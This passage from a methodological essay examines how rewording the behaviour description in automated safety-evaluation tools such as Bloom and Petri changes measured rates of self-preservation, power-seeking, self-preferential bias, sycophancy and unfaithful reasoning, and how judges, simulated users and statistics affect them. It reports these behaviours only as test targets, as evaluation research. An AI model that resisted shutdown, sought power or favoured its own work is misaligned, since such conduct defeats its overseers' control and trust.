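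Low accuracy can also mislead. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that these tests must set aside part of the data, which makes them unsuitable for small data sets, and that they have low statistical power because accuracy can take only certain values. A few hundred test cases may not be enough to detect a modest shift. The standard theory in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) also assumes independent examples, so a researcher comparing suites should compute the *p*-value by shuffling suites and retraining the classifier each time.

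Another measure is the *spread* of a suite, the average dissimilarity between its cases. For *n* cases with embeddings $e_i$, it is

$$S=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr),$$

where the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and smaller for less similar ones. A low value suggests a repetitive suite. This is useful to know, since one wording might produce a hundred versions of the same blackmail plot and another a hundred different situations.

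Spread does not measure what the cases are about, though. In the invented example, two randomly chosen cases have a 62% chance of being different types under either wording, because the shares are the same three numbers in a different order. If the types were equally varied and equally far apart in embedding space, the two wordings would have the same spread despite a distance of 0.3 between their mixes. Bloom's built-in diversity rating, which a model gives to a whole suite on a scale from 1 to 10, has the same limitation. Gupta and colleagues found that it tracked the diversity setting well across suites on delusional sycophancy, which confirms that it measures variety, but two equally varied suites can still contain different kinds of cases.

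### Bloom's political-bias experiment

Gupta and colleagues' experiment on generating political scenarios is a good model for comparing wordings, although they used the same definition of bias throughout. Their baseline was 100 single-turn scenarios written by Claude Opus 4.1 with medium reasoning effort. They changed one part of the set-up at a time and ran every condition three times. A separate model, given a short prompt, classified each scenario by type of question (opinion, policy, or cultural), topic, and *ideological charge* on a five-point scale from conservative-charged through neutral to democratic-charged. It also rated how realistic each scenario was and how well it tested for political bias.

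Changing the generator made a large difference. Claude and Grok 4 strongly favoured questions asking for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 strongly favoured policy questions. Kimi also wrote significantly more conservative-charged questions, while Grok's slanted Democratic and GPT-5's were neutral. Yet all four covered the topics fairly evenly, so someone who sorted the scenarios by topic alone would have concluded that the choice of generator hardly mattered. That would have been a serious oversight in a test of political bias, where the charge of a question is likely to matter more than whether it concerns the economy or foreign affairs. A researcher testing for self-preservation could make the same mistake by sorting cases by industry and ignoring how directly they threatened the system.

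The researchers took the two example prompts from OpenAI's post on political bias, one from each side of the spectrum. The examples made the queries more charged but didn't shift them towards the examples' topics or question types. Bloom's standard prompt may have helped prevent that shift, because it tells the generator to be creative and not to fixate on the examples. An example inside a behaviour description might have the same effect, but nobody has tested this.

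With web search, the generator wrote queries that were overwhelmingly neutral and about policy. But the researchers also added a sentence to the prompt telling the generator to look for inspiration on two party web pages, one Democratic and one Republican. Party platforms consist largely of policy positions, so this sentence may explain the result better than the search tool does. If so, this condition is the closest the experiment comes to showing the effect of a small addition to the generator's instructions.

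The post gives two accounts of the last change, to reasoning effort. The main text says that the generator's reasoning "doesn't meaningfully affect scenario distribution". The appendix says that switching off extended thinking produced an almost perfect balance across the ideological spectrum, and that every change Gupta and colleagues tried caused some systematic shift. Both accounts could be true if the baseline was already nearly balanced, or if the main text refers only to the difference between medium and high effort. The post reports the results in prose and charts, without a table of shares, and doesn't resolve the discrepancy, so the effect of reasoning effort is best treated as unsettled.

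No condition produced many cultural questions. Measuring the distances between suites can't reveal a gap that all of them share, which may come from the definition or the rest of Bloom's prompt. With only three repetitions per condition, a suite-level permutation test of any two conditions also can't reach the 0.05 threshold, though GPT-5's shift is so stark that a test is hardly necessary.

Changes to a prompt don't always have a detectable effect. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, had open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters write training data for language tasks such as sentiment classification. They used four prompting strategies: basic instructions, two added examples, examples chosen to cover easy, hard and ambiguous cases, and an explicit request for ambiguous cases. To measure difficulty, they trained a smaller model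 on the data and tracked how confident it was in the right answer for each item and how much this confidence varied during training. The differences between strategies followed no consistent pattern. Even asking directly for ambiguous examples had no reliable effect, so a single instruction may not be enough to control the share of borderline cases. However, the measure covers only how learnable the examples were, and their subject matter could have changed without affecting it.

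### Trait names and fuller definitions

Brooks's study comes closer to testing a change of description, although it concerns questionnaires for people. Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 3 27B-IT, wrote statements for a test of the Big Five, the five broad personality traits that psychologists commonly measure. Each trait had four narrower attributes; those for neuroticism were anxious, depressed, emotional and insecure. One set of instructions gave the model only the names of the trait and its attributes. The other added a definition of each attribute and some behavioural indicators, which for "anxious" included worrying before events and expecting things to go wrong. Each combination of model, instructions and trait had 20 runs of 80 statements, for a total of 400 runs and 32,000 statements.

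The fuller version also included advice on writing items and told the generator to express each attribute through concrete behaviour without naming it. A filter then rejected any statement that used the name of the trait or attribute, while the names-only version allowed these words. Brooks says the study compares the two versions as wholes, so it can't show how much of any difference came from the definitions and how much from the filter.

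The packages produced different statements. Those from the names-only package were closer in embedding space to the names of the traits and attributes, and those from the fuller package were closer to the behavioural indicators. Brooks measured how much closer each statement was to its intended indicators than to the nearest competing ones. In one embedding model, the fuller package's advantage on this measure was 0.222 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.202 to 0.242. Brooks acknowledges that this result is partly circular, because the generator had read the same indicators that were used in the measurement. The result shows that the generator followed the fuller text, but not that the statements were better.

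Another comparison avoids the circularity by looking only at the statements. Brooks calculated how much more similar two statements for the same attribute were than two statements for different attributes of the same trait. The fuller package widened this gap for both generators under all five embedding models. The increase ranged from 0.008 to 0.032 on the cosine scale, and in every embedding model it was roughly two to three times as large for Qwen as for Gemma. So the fuller package gave the attributes more distinct content. The gap could have widened because statements for one attribute became more repetitive or because those for different attributes moved further apart, and this comparison can't separate the two.

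If the same thing happened with behaviour descriptions, replacing a bare name with a definition and concrete signs would draw the cases towards those signs, as one would expect. This fits Meridian Labs' advice to list concrete mechanisms. But Brooks's design could not have detected a change in the mix of cases across attributes. Every run continued until it had exactly 20 statements for each attribute, so the total variation distance between the packages, with attributes as the types, is zero by construction, and all the differences lie within attributes. Most behaviour descriptions set no such quotas, so a generator working from one can change the proportions as well.

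The largest differences in the study came entirely from how Brooks measured and selected the statements, not from the instructions. Brooks ran the same statements through a screening procedure that removes redundant and unstable ones, once with each of five embedding models. Across pairs of embedding models, the 40-statement questionnaires assembled from the results shared a median of only six statements. One statement, about acknowledging another person's superior skill, was closest to "humble" in three of the models and to "compassionate" in the other two.

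When researchers compare wordings with embeddings, the choice of embedding model can affect the result even if the test cases stay the same. The size of this effect can also differ between sets of instructions. When Qwen wrote statements about anxiety under the names-only package, screening with one embedding model kept 46.3 percentage points more of them than screening with another. Under the fuller package, it kept only 0.8 points more. A researcher should therefore use one embedding model for every suite, then repeat the whole comparison with a second. If a difference between wordings appears with only one of the two models, reading the test cases is a better way to check it than trying a third model.

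## Attributing a difference in measured rates

A researcher who knows how the case mix shifts between two wordings can work out how much of a gap in rates the shift explains. In the invented self-preservation example, the shares of shutdown, goal and resource cases were 50%, 30% and 20% for wording A (the full definition) and 20%, 30% and 50% for wording B (without the shutdown clause). Suppose that the target model shows self-preservation in 60% of shutdown cases, 20% of goal cases and 10% of resource cases, whichever wording produced them. Multiplying each share by the rate for its type and adding up gives

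$$R_A = 0.5(0.6)+0.3(0.2)+0.2(0.1)=0.38,$$
$$R_B = 0.2(0.6)+0.3(0.2)+0.5(0.1)=0.23.$$

All 15 points of the gap are a *case effect*, meaning that they arise because the generator wrote different cases.

### How far a change of mix can move a rate

With $p_k$ and $q_k$ as the shares of type *k* under the two wordings and $r_k$ as the target model's rate on that type, the gap is

$$R_A-R_B=\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,r_k.$$

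Some types have a larger share under wording A, and their surpluses add up to *d*, the total variation distance between the mixes. Both sets of shares sum to 1, so the shortfalls of the remaining types also add up to *d*. The gap is as large as it can be when the whole surplus falls on the type with the highest rate and the whole shortfall on the type with the lowest. Therefore

$$|R_A-R_B|\le d\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min}).$$

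In the example, the limit is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 points, and the gap reaches it because resource cases gain all the share that shutdown cases lose. If goal cases had gained that share instead, the gap would have been 12 points. A target model with the same rate on every type would show no gap.

A researcher who has tested a model on wording A's cases can use the bound before testing it on wording B's. The researcher generates wording B's cases, sorts them by type, and calculates how far the new mix could move the rate. The calculation assumes that the model's rate on each type stays the same under both wordings.

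A change of mix can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model shows self-preservation in 30% of cases of every type, so its overall rate is 30% under any mix. With wording A it looks safer than the first model (30% against 38%), and with wording B it looks less safe (30% against 23%). Each ranking is correct for its own suite. When both models are tested on the same mix, the ranking can reverse only if each model has the higher rate on at least one type, so publishing rates by type lets readers see whether a reversal is possible.

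Models tested with different wordings can even be ranked in the wrong order. A third model with rates of 50%, 15% and 5%, each lower than the first model's, would score 30.5% on wording A's cases, while the first model scores 23% on wording B's. A reader who compared the two published figures would wrongly conclude that the first model is safer.

### When rates within a type differ too

Shutdown cases written from wording A might threaten immediate deletion, while those from wording B mention a routine restart. The target model's rate on shutdown cases would then differ between wordings. With $r_k^A$ and $r_k^B$ for the two rates, the gap splits exactly into two parts:

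$$R_A-R_B=\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,\frac{r_k^A+r_k^B}{2}+\sum_k \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}\,(r_k^A-r_k^B).$$

The left sum is the *mix component*, which comes from the different shares, and the right sum is the *within-type component*. Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses a version with a separate interaction term to distinguish changes in the mix of jobs from changes within them. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) sets out a regression version, which replaces the types with measured features. Here, those might include how many hours the model has left before shutdown.

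Suppose that wording B's cases give rates of 40% for shutdown, 20% for goals and 20% for resources, while wording A's rates stay at 60%, 20% and 10%. Wording B's overall rate is then 24%, which leaves a gap of 14 points. The formula above weights the two wordings equally, but a researcher could also calculate the mix component from one wording's rates alone and assign the rest of the gap to the within-type component. In this example, the choice greatly affects the size of each component.

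| Rates used for the mix component | Mix component | Within-type component |
|---|---|---|
| Wording A's | 15 points | −1 point |
| Wording B's | 6 points | 8 points |
| Average of the two | 10.5 points | 3.5 points |

The change of mix explains slightly more than the whole gap when calculated with wording A's rates, but less than half of it with wording B's. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusions of the regression version in the same way. Averaging makes sense for two rewordings because neither is the natural baseline, but when the versions disagree this much, a researcher should report all of them.

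The split also depends on how finely the researcher sorts the cases. Dividing shutdown cases into deletions and restarts would move some of the within-type component into the mix component. The decomposition therefore doesn't identify causes. Rates within a type could differ because the cases were harsher or because the judge was stricter, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

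### Crossing the descriptions

In most pipelines the same description goes to the generator and the judge, so comparing two wordings changes both at once. To separate them, the researcher scores each set of transcripts twice, once with each description. These elicitation rates are invented and don't continue the previous example:

| | Judge uses description A | Judge uses description B |
|---|---|---|
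| **Cases written from A** | 40% | 33% |
| **Cases written from B** | 30% | 24% |

If one researcher used description A throughout and another used description B, they would see only the 40% and the 24%, a gap of 16 points. The other two cells are needed to split that gap into its two parts. Switching from cases A to cases B lowers the rate by 10 points when the judge uses description A and by 9 when it uses description B, an average case effect of 9.5 points. Switching the judge from description A to description B lowers the rate by 7 points on cases A and by 6 on cases B, an average *scoring effect* of 6.5 points. The two averages always add up to the full gap. The one-point difference between 10 and 9 is an interaction. If it were large, the case effect would depend heavily on which description the judge used, and the averages would be a poor summary.

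The scoring effect is easier to measure because it needs no new conversations, and the measurement is also more precise. Suppose the top row is based on 100 transcripts from cases A, and that scoring them with description B moves nine below the threshold and two above it. The net change is 7 points, with a 95% margin of about 6. Comparing two separate sets of 100 transcripts at the same rates would give a margin of about 13 points.

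Petri Bloom stores the scenarios and the judge's marking scheme as separate, editable files, so a researcher can combine scenarios from one wording with a marking scheme from the other. But a model writes the marking scheme, and the same description could have produced many different ones. Generating several schemes from each wording would show whether a scoring effect comes from the wording or from chance variation between schemes. According to the documentation from Meridian Labs, the description itself also drives the scoring, so the judge's full prompt is worth checking for text from the other wording.

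### A simulated user that has read the description

The table counts the conversations as part of the cases. But in Bloom the description also guides the simulated user, so the case effect of 9.5 points could reflect both the scenarios and the simulated user.

Gupta and colleagues show that this stage can matter a good deal. They had four models run the same 50 scenarios for each of three quirks, with one judge throughout. For a quirk that makes the target model increasingly peppy, the quirky and normal models scored only one point apart on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 simulated the user, but about six points apart with the other simulating models. They changed the simulating model, not the description, so the result doesn't show how much a rewording would matter at this stage.

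One way to isolate the simulated user is to cross its description as well, running each set of scenarios once with each. In invented figures that match the left-hand column of the table:

| Judge uses description A throughout | User simulated from A | User simulated from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Scenarios from A** | 40% | 36% |
| **Scenarios from B** | 33% | 30% |

On average, the scenarios account for 6.5 of the 10 points and the simulated user for 3.5. The full design has four sets of conversations, each judged twice.

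Other options use fewer resources. The researcher could give the simulated user the same neutral instructions in every run. This removes the simulated user's contribution to the difference, but may also make it worse at drawing out the behaviour. For behaviours that fit into a single message, Bloom can also run static tests, in which the scenario writer specifies the exact prompts and the next stage uses them word for word.

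### What judges do with a changed description

Unlike the case effect, the scoring effect has some direct evidence from safety testing. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge every response with each of 12 prompts. The prompts shared one definition of harm but differed in surface wording, in whether the judge assessed single claims or the whole response, and in whether it was given an expert persona. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across all 12 prompts, and from 13.3% to 33.3% among prompts that differed only in surface wording.

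GPT-4.1's rate moved by at most 2.1 points, and the models at the two ends of the ranking kept their places under almost every prompt. The reversals were among models with similar rates. GLM-5, for example, looked less safe than Sonnet under some prompts and safer under others. Copyright requests were by far the most sensitive to the choice of prompt, with a swing of 39.6 points, probably because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The study has no human labels to show which prompt was right. Zhang also did not repeat any prompt unchanged, although random variation in single verdicts is unlikely to move a rate by 20 points across 400 responses.

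Repeating the run with the original wording is essential when the effect is smaller. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the safety policy that a judge applied while keeping the records of AI agents' actions fixed. All three annotators had to agree that each rewording kept the policy's meaning on six dimensions, including its scope and its exceptions. The researchers also ran each original prompt three times to measure how often a judge contradicted itself on the same prompt.

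GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts after a rewording, but its verdicts also differed 6.8% of the time on identical prompts. The excess of 1.1 points was not statistically significant, so these changes are not good evidence of sensitivity to wording. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts differed only 1.1% of the time on identical prompts, but rewordings changed a further 7.6% of them. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess, although its verdicts differed 6.3% of the time on identical prompts. A judge's consistency on identical prompts therefore does not show whether it is sensitive to wording.

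The number of changed verdicts can also be far larger than the change in the rate, since changes in opposite directions cancel. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varied the judge of a general benchmark while keeping the responses fixed. An unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts. A researcher who rescores transcripts with a second description should count the changes in each direction and compare those counts with the counts from an unchanged rerun.

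If the scoring effect is close to zero, the judge may interpret the two descriptions the same way, or neither may have much influence on its scores. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the criterion, so that a judge following it should have reversed its verdict every time. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% of those with LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty, though the researchers checked the pairs by hand. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) similarly reports that most judges could not adapt to altered definitions of safety.

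Weng and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and all but one of the changes went from unsafe to safe. A test like this belongs alongside any measurement of the scoring effect. For self-preservation, the researcher could have the judge score the same transcripts with the existence-only definition. Scores should fall for transcripts in which the target model protects only its goals. If they don't, a small scoring effect between two rewordings is weak evidence that the rewordings are equivalent.

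### How much chance alone can do

At a true rate of 30%, the difference between two suites of 100 independent runs has a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.3\times0.7}{100}}\approx 0.127,$$

or about 13 points. Two identical descriptions could easily give 25% and 35%. To bring the margin down to 5 points, each suite would need about 650 runs.

The margin widens further when test cases are related to one another. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped similar prompts in four tests of resistance to attack and found that the usual methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same range applied to the two suites here, the 13-point margin would grow to between 14 and 30 points.

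Published benchmarks show that rates can move by several points when nobody has changed anything on purpose. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one set of 95 tool-use tasks, in which scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The evaluator wrote new marking criteria for each run, much as Petri Bloom would if a researcher regenerated the suite. Independent tasks at the same average score would give a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points, so chance could account for most of the spread. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found smaller but still problematic ranges of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs, across 60,000 attempts at tasks. The variation remained even with the models' temperature, which controls randomness in their output, set to zero.

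### Several wordings, several suites

Comparing two wordings shows whether those two differ. To learn how much rates vary across reasonable wordings, a researcher needs a larger sample of wordings and at least two suites from each. Here is an invented result for six wordings, each with three suites of 100 runs.

| Wording | Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Suite 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 8% | 17% | 12% |
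| 2 | 19% | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 3 | 14% | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| 4 | 23% | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| 5 | 25% | 29% | 21% | 25% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 29% | 28% |

The six averages have a standard deviation of 6 points, and suites from the same wording have one of 4 points. Chance inflates the 6, because each average still contains some of the variation between suites. If $\sigma_w$ is the true standard deviation between wordings, $\sigma_s$ the one between suites of the same wording, and *m* the number of suites per wording, then the variance of the averages is $\sigma_w^2+\sigma_s^2/m$. Solving for the wording component gives

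$$\sigma_w=\sqrt{6^2-\frac{4^2}{3}}\approx 5.5.$$

Two wordings chosen at random would differ by about 6 points on average, even with unlimited suites for each.

Six wordings give an imprecise estimate of the component, with a rough 95% interval from 3 to nearly 15 points. More suites from the same six wordings would barely narrow that interval or improve the estimate of the overall average. The 18 suites in the table give that average a standard error of about 2.4 points. The standard error would be 5.6 points if all 18 had come from one wording, and 2.1 points with nine wordings and two suites each.

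Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes the equivalent point about judges. Some judges favour certain models more than other judges do, and adding test items doesn't average this out because every item goes to the same judge. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the systems. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, reliability with one judge could not exceed 0.80 however many items the test had, even when Anand considered only current judge models.

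A comparison of two models with one wording has the same weakness. A rewording that raised every model's rate by 5 points would not affect the comparison, but one that moves one model's rate more than another's does. Wording B, for example, lowered the first model's rate by 15 points and left the second's unchanged. If $\sigma_{mw}$ is the standard deviation of these model-specific shifts, the smallest difference between two models that a researcher can reliably detect with one wording is $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{mw}$, following Anand's formula for judges. If $\sigma_{mw}$ were 3 points, that difference would be about 8 points, no matter how many cases the researcher ran.

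The wording component is meaningful only for a stated population of wordings. A sensible choice is rewordings that have passed the rater check, excluding deliberate changes such as the existence-only definition. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) takes a similar approach, although its prompts did not describe behaviours to test for. It treats three families of prompts as a sample of the strategies in common use and finds that they contribute little variance compared with other sources. Three is a very small sample for estimating a variance, so a component near zero from so few wordings is weak evidence that wording has little effect.

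### Repeating Bloom's suites, scenarios and judgments

Gupta and colleagues repeated their tests at three levels without changing the description. A wording effect has to be distinguishable from the variation they found.

For their main benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues generated three suites for each combination of model and behaviour, and the elicitation rates mostly had small standard deviations. They also ran five suites each for self-preservation, delusional sycophancy, and unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's stated reasoning doesn't match what it does. Rates for self-preservation varied most. The behaviour itself may not explain this, because each of the three tests also used a different evaluator and target model. The self-preservation test used GPT-5 to run the conversations and Grok 4 as the target model. Gupta and colleagues attribute the extra variation to GPT-5's inconsistent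 judging and to the greater variability of longer conversations.

Each of 50 scenarios was run five times. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave similar scores each time, while those with middling averages varied a lot. Ten scenarios, each written in five slightly different versions, showed the same pattern across versions.

Part of this pattern follows from the limits of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, a scenario can average 1.5 only if nearly all its scores are 1 or 2, whereas an average of 5.5 could come from steady scores of 5 and 6 or from a mixture of 1s and 10s. The largest possible standard deviation at an average of *a* is $\sqrt{(a-1)(10-a)}$, which is 4.5 at the midpoint but only about 2 at an average of 1.5. The scale allows more variation in the middle but doesn't require it, so the finding is still informative. Gupta and colleagues explain that small differences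 in the interaction can change the outcome in scenarios with middling averages. If the simulated user pushes slightly harder in one run, the target model may give in, which then shapes the rest of the conversation.

At the later stages, a rewording probably also affects these unstable scenarios most. A slightly different instruction to the simulated user, or a slightly stricter judge, can move a run across the threshold of 7 if it was already close, but is unlikely to affect a scenario where the model always complies or always refuses.

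Finally, they had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude models, particularly Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially for self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning. They also varied more without extended reasoning than with it. The team added unique text to each prompt so that the system couldn't reuse a stored answer. This precaution matters because in Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first exact copies that the service had saved, which made every judge look perfectly consistent.

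Repeating scenarios cannot replace generating new suites. If 30 of a suite's 100 scenarios always produce the behaviour and the other 70 never do, every rerun gives exactly 30%, but a new suite from the same description might contain 22 or 38 scenarios that always produce it. Petri Bloom's option for running each scenario several times therefore measures only the variation that arises after the scenarios are generated. By default, it also averages each scenario's scores, so a scenario that scores 9, 9, 9, 3 and 3 averages 6.6 and misses the threshold, although three of its five runs reached it. Counting the runs that reach the threshold before averaging keeps the elicitation rate comparable.

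### What a hierarchical model adds

The calculation with six wordings works because every wording has three suites and every suite has 100 runs. Real data are usually less tidy. A *hierarchical model* estimates all the sources of variation together, and it copes with unequal numbers. A simple version gives run *i*, from scenario *c* in suite *s* of wording *w*, a probability $\pi_i$ of showing the behaviour, where

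$$\log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i}=\alpha+u_w+v_s+t_c.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall level, and the other terms are shifts due to the wording, the suite and the scenario. The statistical model treats each kind of shift as a sample from a distribution centred on zero and estimates that distribution's width. The width for $u_w$ is the wording component, measured in log-odds. The estimate comes with an interval, which matters because so few wordings give an imprecise estimate. If the researcher adds a term for case type, the remaining width for $u_w$ measures how much wordings differ for reasons other than their mix of case types. With several target models, another term can capture shifts specific to one combination of target model and wording.

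The model also moves each wording's estimate towards the overall average, by an amount that depends on how noisy the data are. In the invented table, the wording component makes up 85% of the variance of the averages, so an estimate keeps roughly 85% of its distance from the overall average of 20%. Wording 6 would go from 28% to about 27%. With one suite per wording, an estimate would keep only about 66% of its distance. This adjustment guards against the common mistake of running many wordings once each and reporting the gap between the highest and lowest rates as though none of it were due to chance.

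Llewellyn and colleagues apply a hierarchical model to related prompts. Their model groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, estimates the number of groups from the data, and assumes that prompts in the same group have the same success rate. In one of the four tests of resistance to attack, simple averages put the success rate at 31% for one small model and 21% for another. The hierarchical estimates were 26% and 24%, so most of the apparent difference between the models disappeared.

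This method gives every group equal weight in the overall rate, however many prompts the group contains, which matters to anyone using it to compare wordings. Applied to the example at the start of this section, with the three case types as the groups, it would give (60% + 20% + 10%) / 3 = 30% for both wordings. The 15-point case effect would vanish, and the first model would tie with the second. Equal weighting is useful if the researcher wants a rate that doesn't depend on the generator's proportions, but measuring how much the wording matters requires weighting each type by its actual share of the cases.

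## What size of shift to expect

Searches of preprints posted since mid-2025 found no experiment that rewords only the behaviour description and measures how often the target model shows the behaviour under each wording. The searches did not cover forums or news sites, so one may exist there.

The nearest candidate for an estimate is *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a paper on making Petri's tests more realistic. In Petri, an auditor model reads a *seed instruction* that specifies the type of test, then builds a scenario from it while talking to the target model. For tests of coding agents, the researchers chose the 12 seed instructions that suited such agents best and added a rephrased version of each, so that their results would depend less on exact wording. Adding these versions doesn't measure the effect of wording, but comparing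 each instruction with its rephrased version would, though not very precisely. If the difference in rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across pairs (an invented figure), the average difference over 12 pairs would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

All the other evidence is indirect and mainly concerns the case effect, since the judge studies already measure the scoring effect. The most relevant experiments keep the definition of the behaviour, change something else that the generator reads, and measure rates on the new cases. The next most relevant use a different model or method to write new cases from the same description. Experiments that reword a prompt for the target model are the least relevant because they involve no generator.

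The results range from practically no change to a gap of 63 points. Small shifts seem to go with rewordings that keep the situation the same, and large ones with changes to what the test cases are about. Nobody has measured how often an ordinary rewording of a description changes the subject of the test cases.

### One example transcript in Bloom

The closest comparison is Gupta and colleagues' study of self-preferential bias. They tested four Claude models and varied the number of example transcripts in the seed configuration from zero to four. The examples copied a test that Anthropic had used for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that test, the target model has to pick the best of several items, such as poems or code snippets, one of which is labelled as its own work.

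Going from no examples to one raised the measured rates, and further examples of the same kind added progressively less. Gupta and colleagues show the size of the rise only in charts. Elsewhere in the study, they describe Sonnet 4's rates as much lower than in the four-example test and attribute this to the lack of examples.

Without an example, Opus 4.1 wrote a different kind of test. In one scenario, the target model ranks three anonymous abstracts in computational linguistics, one of which describes a training method like Claude's. In another, it compares three Python versions of binary search, one in Claude's coding style. The target model isn't told which option is its own, so a model that favours its own work will show this only if it recognises that work. Its measured rate should therefore fall even if its preferences stay the same.

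The definition arguably called for the labelled format, since it concerns models that "knowingly" favour themselves, but Opus 4.1 did not interpret it that way. Mentioning labelled options in the description might have had the same effect as the example. But most rewordings would probably have a smaller effect, because a full transcript shows the generator a complete test that worked, which is a much stronger hint than a changed clause.

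In the tests of models with known quirks, adding examples did not noticeably widen the difference between the scores Bloom gave to quirky and ordinary models. For each of ten quirks, Gupta and colleagues ran three suites of 50 conversations with a model prompted to show the quirk, and the same number with an ordinary model. They did this with and without examples. Bloom gave the two models clearly different scores for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the prompted one.

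This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong behaviour from a description alone. It is weaker evidence about rewording, because Gupta and colleagues gave each quirky model the same text as the generator, and a test and a model that share a description are likely to fit each other well. They did not try the harder test of rewording the description for the generator alone.

### Rankings of the four Claude models

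A change that moves every model's rate may still leave their order intact. To check this, Gupta and colleagues used *Kendall's W*, which measures how well several rankings of the same models agree. Suppose that *m* settings each rank *n* models. Let $R_i$ be the sum of model *i*'s ranks and $\bar{R}$ the average of those sums. Then

$$W=\frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}.$$

W is 1 if every setting gives the same ranking, and 0 if all the models have the same rank total. Random rankings give an average W of 1/*m*, which is 0.2 for five settings and 0.25 for four.

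| What changed | Settings | W | *p*-value | Average correlation between two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Conversation length | 1, 2, 5 or 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | Four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The last column is not in the post. It is calculated from W as $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, with $m = 5$ if zero to four examples count as five settings.

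Gupta and colleagues conclude that the rankings were mostly robust to the number of examples and the length of the conversation. This holds for Sonnet 4.5, which showed the least bias in nearly every setting. But Kendall's W gives little evidence that the other three models kept a stable order. If one model always came last and the other three were ordered at random, W would average 0.68 over five settings and 0.70 over four, slightly more than the reported 0.66 and 0.63.

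Reasoning effort seems to have affected even Sonnet 4.5's rank. If one of four models were alone in last place for bias at every effort level, W could not be lower than 0.6. W was 0.38, so Sonnet 4.5 must have lost or shared last place at least once, although Gupta and colleagues write that it remained the least biased.

Each of these settings affects the tests less directly than a new definition would, and a rewording could disrupt a ranking more or less than they do. But the pattern matches the one in the studies of judges, where a clear outlier tends to keep its rank while models with similar rates swap theirs. With four example transcripts, Bloom also reproduced the order of the four models in Anthropic's test. The two tests measured self-preference differently, so their rates weren't comparable, but the order stayed the same with a new set of items in the same format.

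### Two sets of questions for the same categories

The MATS team found the 63-point gap in 2024 when it re-analysed Anthropic's Advanced AI Risk data set, the multiple-choice questions that the team's own method was meant to improve on. People wrote about a third of the 24,500 questions, and language models wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked. The questions are about a model's own inclinations, so they test how it describes itself rather than how it behaves.

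The team gave both the human-written and model-written sets to two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. The average gap between a model's answers to the two sets was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku, although the answers should have been much alike if both sets measured the same thing equally well. The most extreme case was power-seeking, where Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The team repeated the tests four times and found significant differences in 14 of the 16 categories.

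A 63-point gap is hard to explain by a change in the mix of question types alone. By the bound in the previous section, at least 63% of the questions would have to change type, even if Haiku always gave the power-seeking answer to one type and never to another. Some of the gap may come from faults in the questions. The team found wrong answer labels, missing answer choices and hints about the expected answer. When the label is wrong, a refusal of power is scored as a power-seeking answer, whatever the question is about.

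They then had a newer model write a new set of questions from the original definitions and examples. The average gap fell to 2–3 points, but only after they also told the model which topics to cover. They found these topics by running the human-written questions through *topic modelling*, which picks out groups of words that tend to occur together. The resulting prompts asked, for example, for scenarios about the presidency and improving the United States, or about choices in overseeing others.

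The definition of power-seeking does not mention the presidency. The people who wrote the questions evidently thought of it anyway, but the generator did not give it the same prominence until someone mentioned it. A model may well turn down the chance to run a country and still accept more server access than its job requires. Both kinds of question fit the definition, so a writer who favours one changes the rate while still following the definition.

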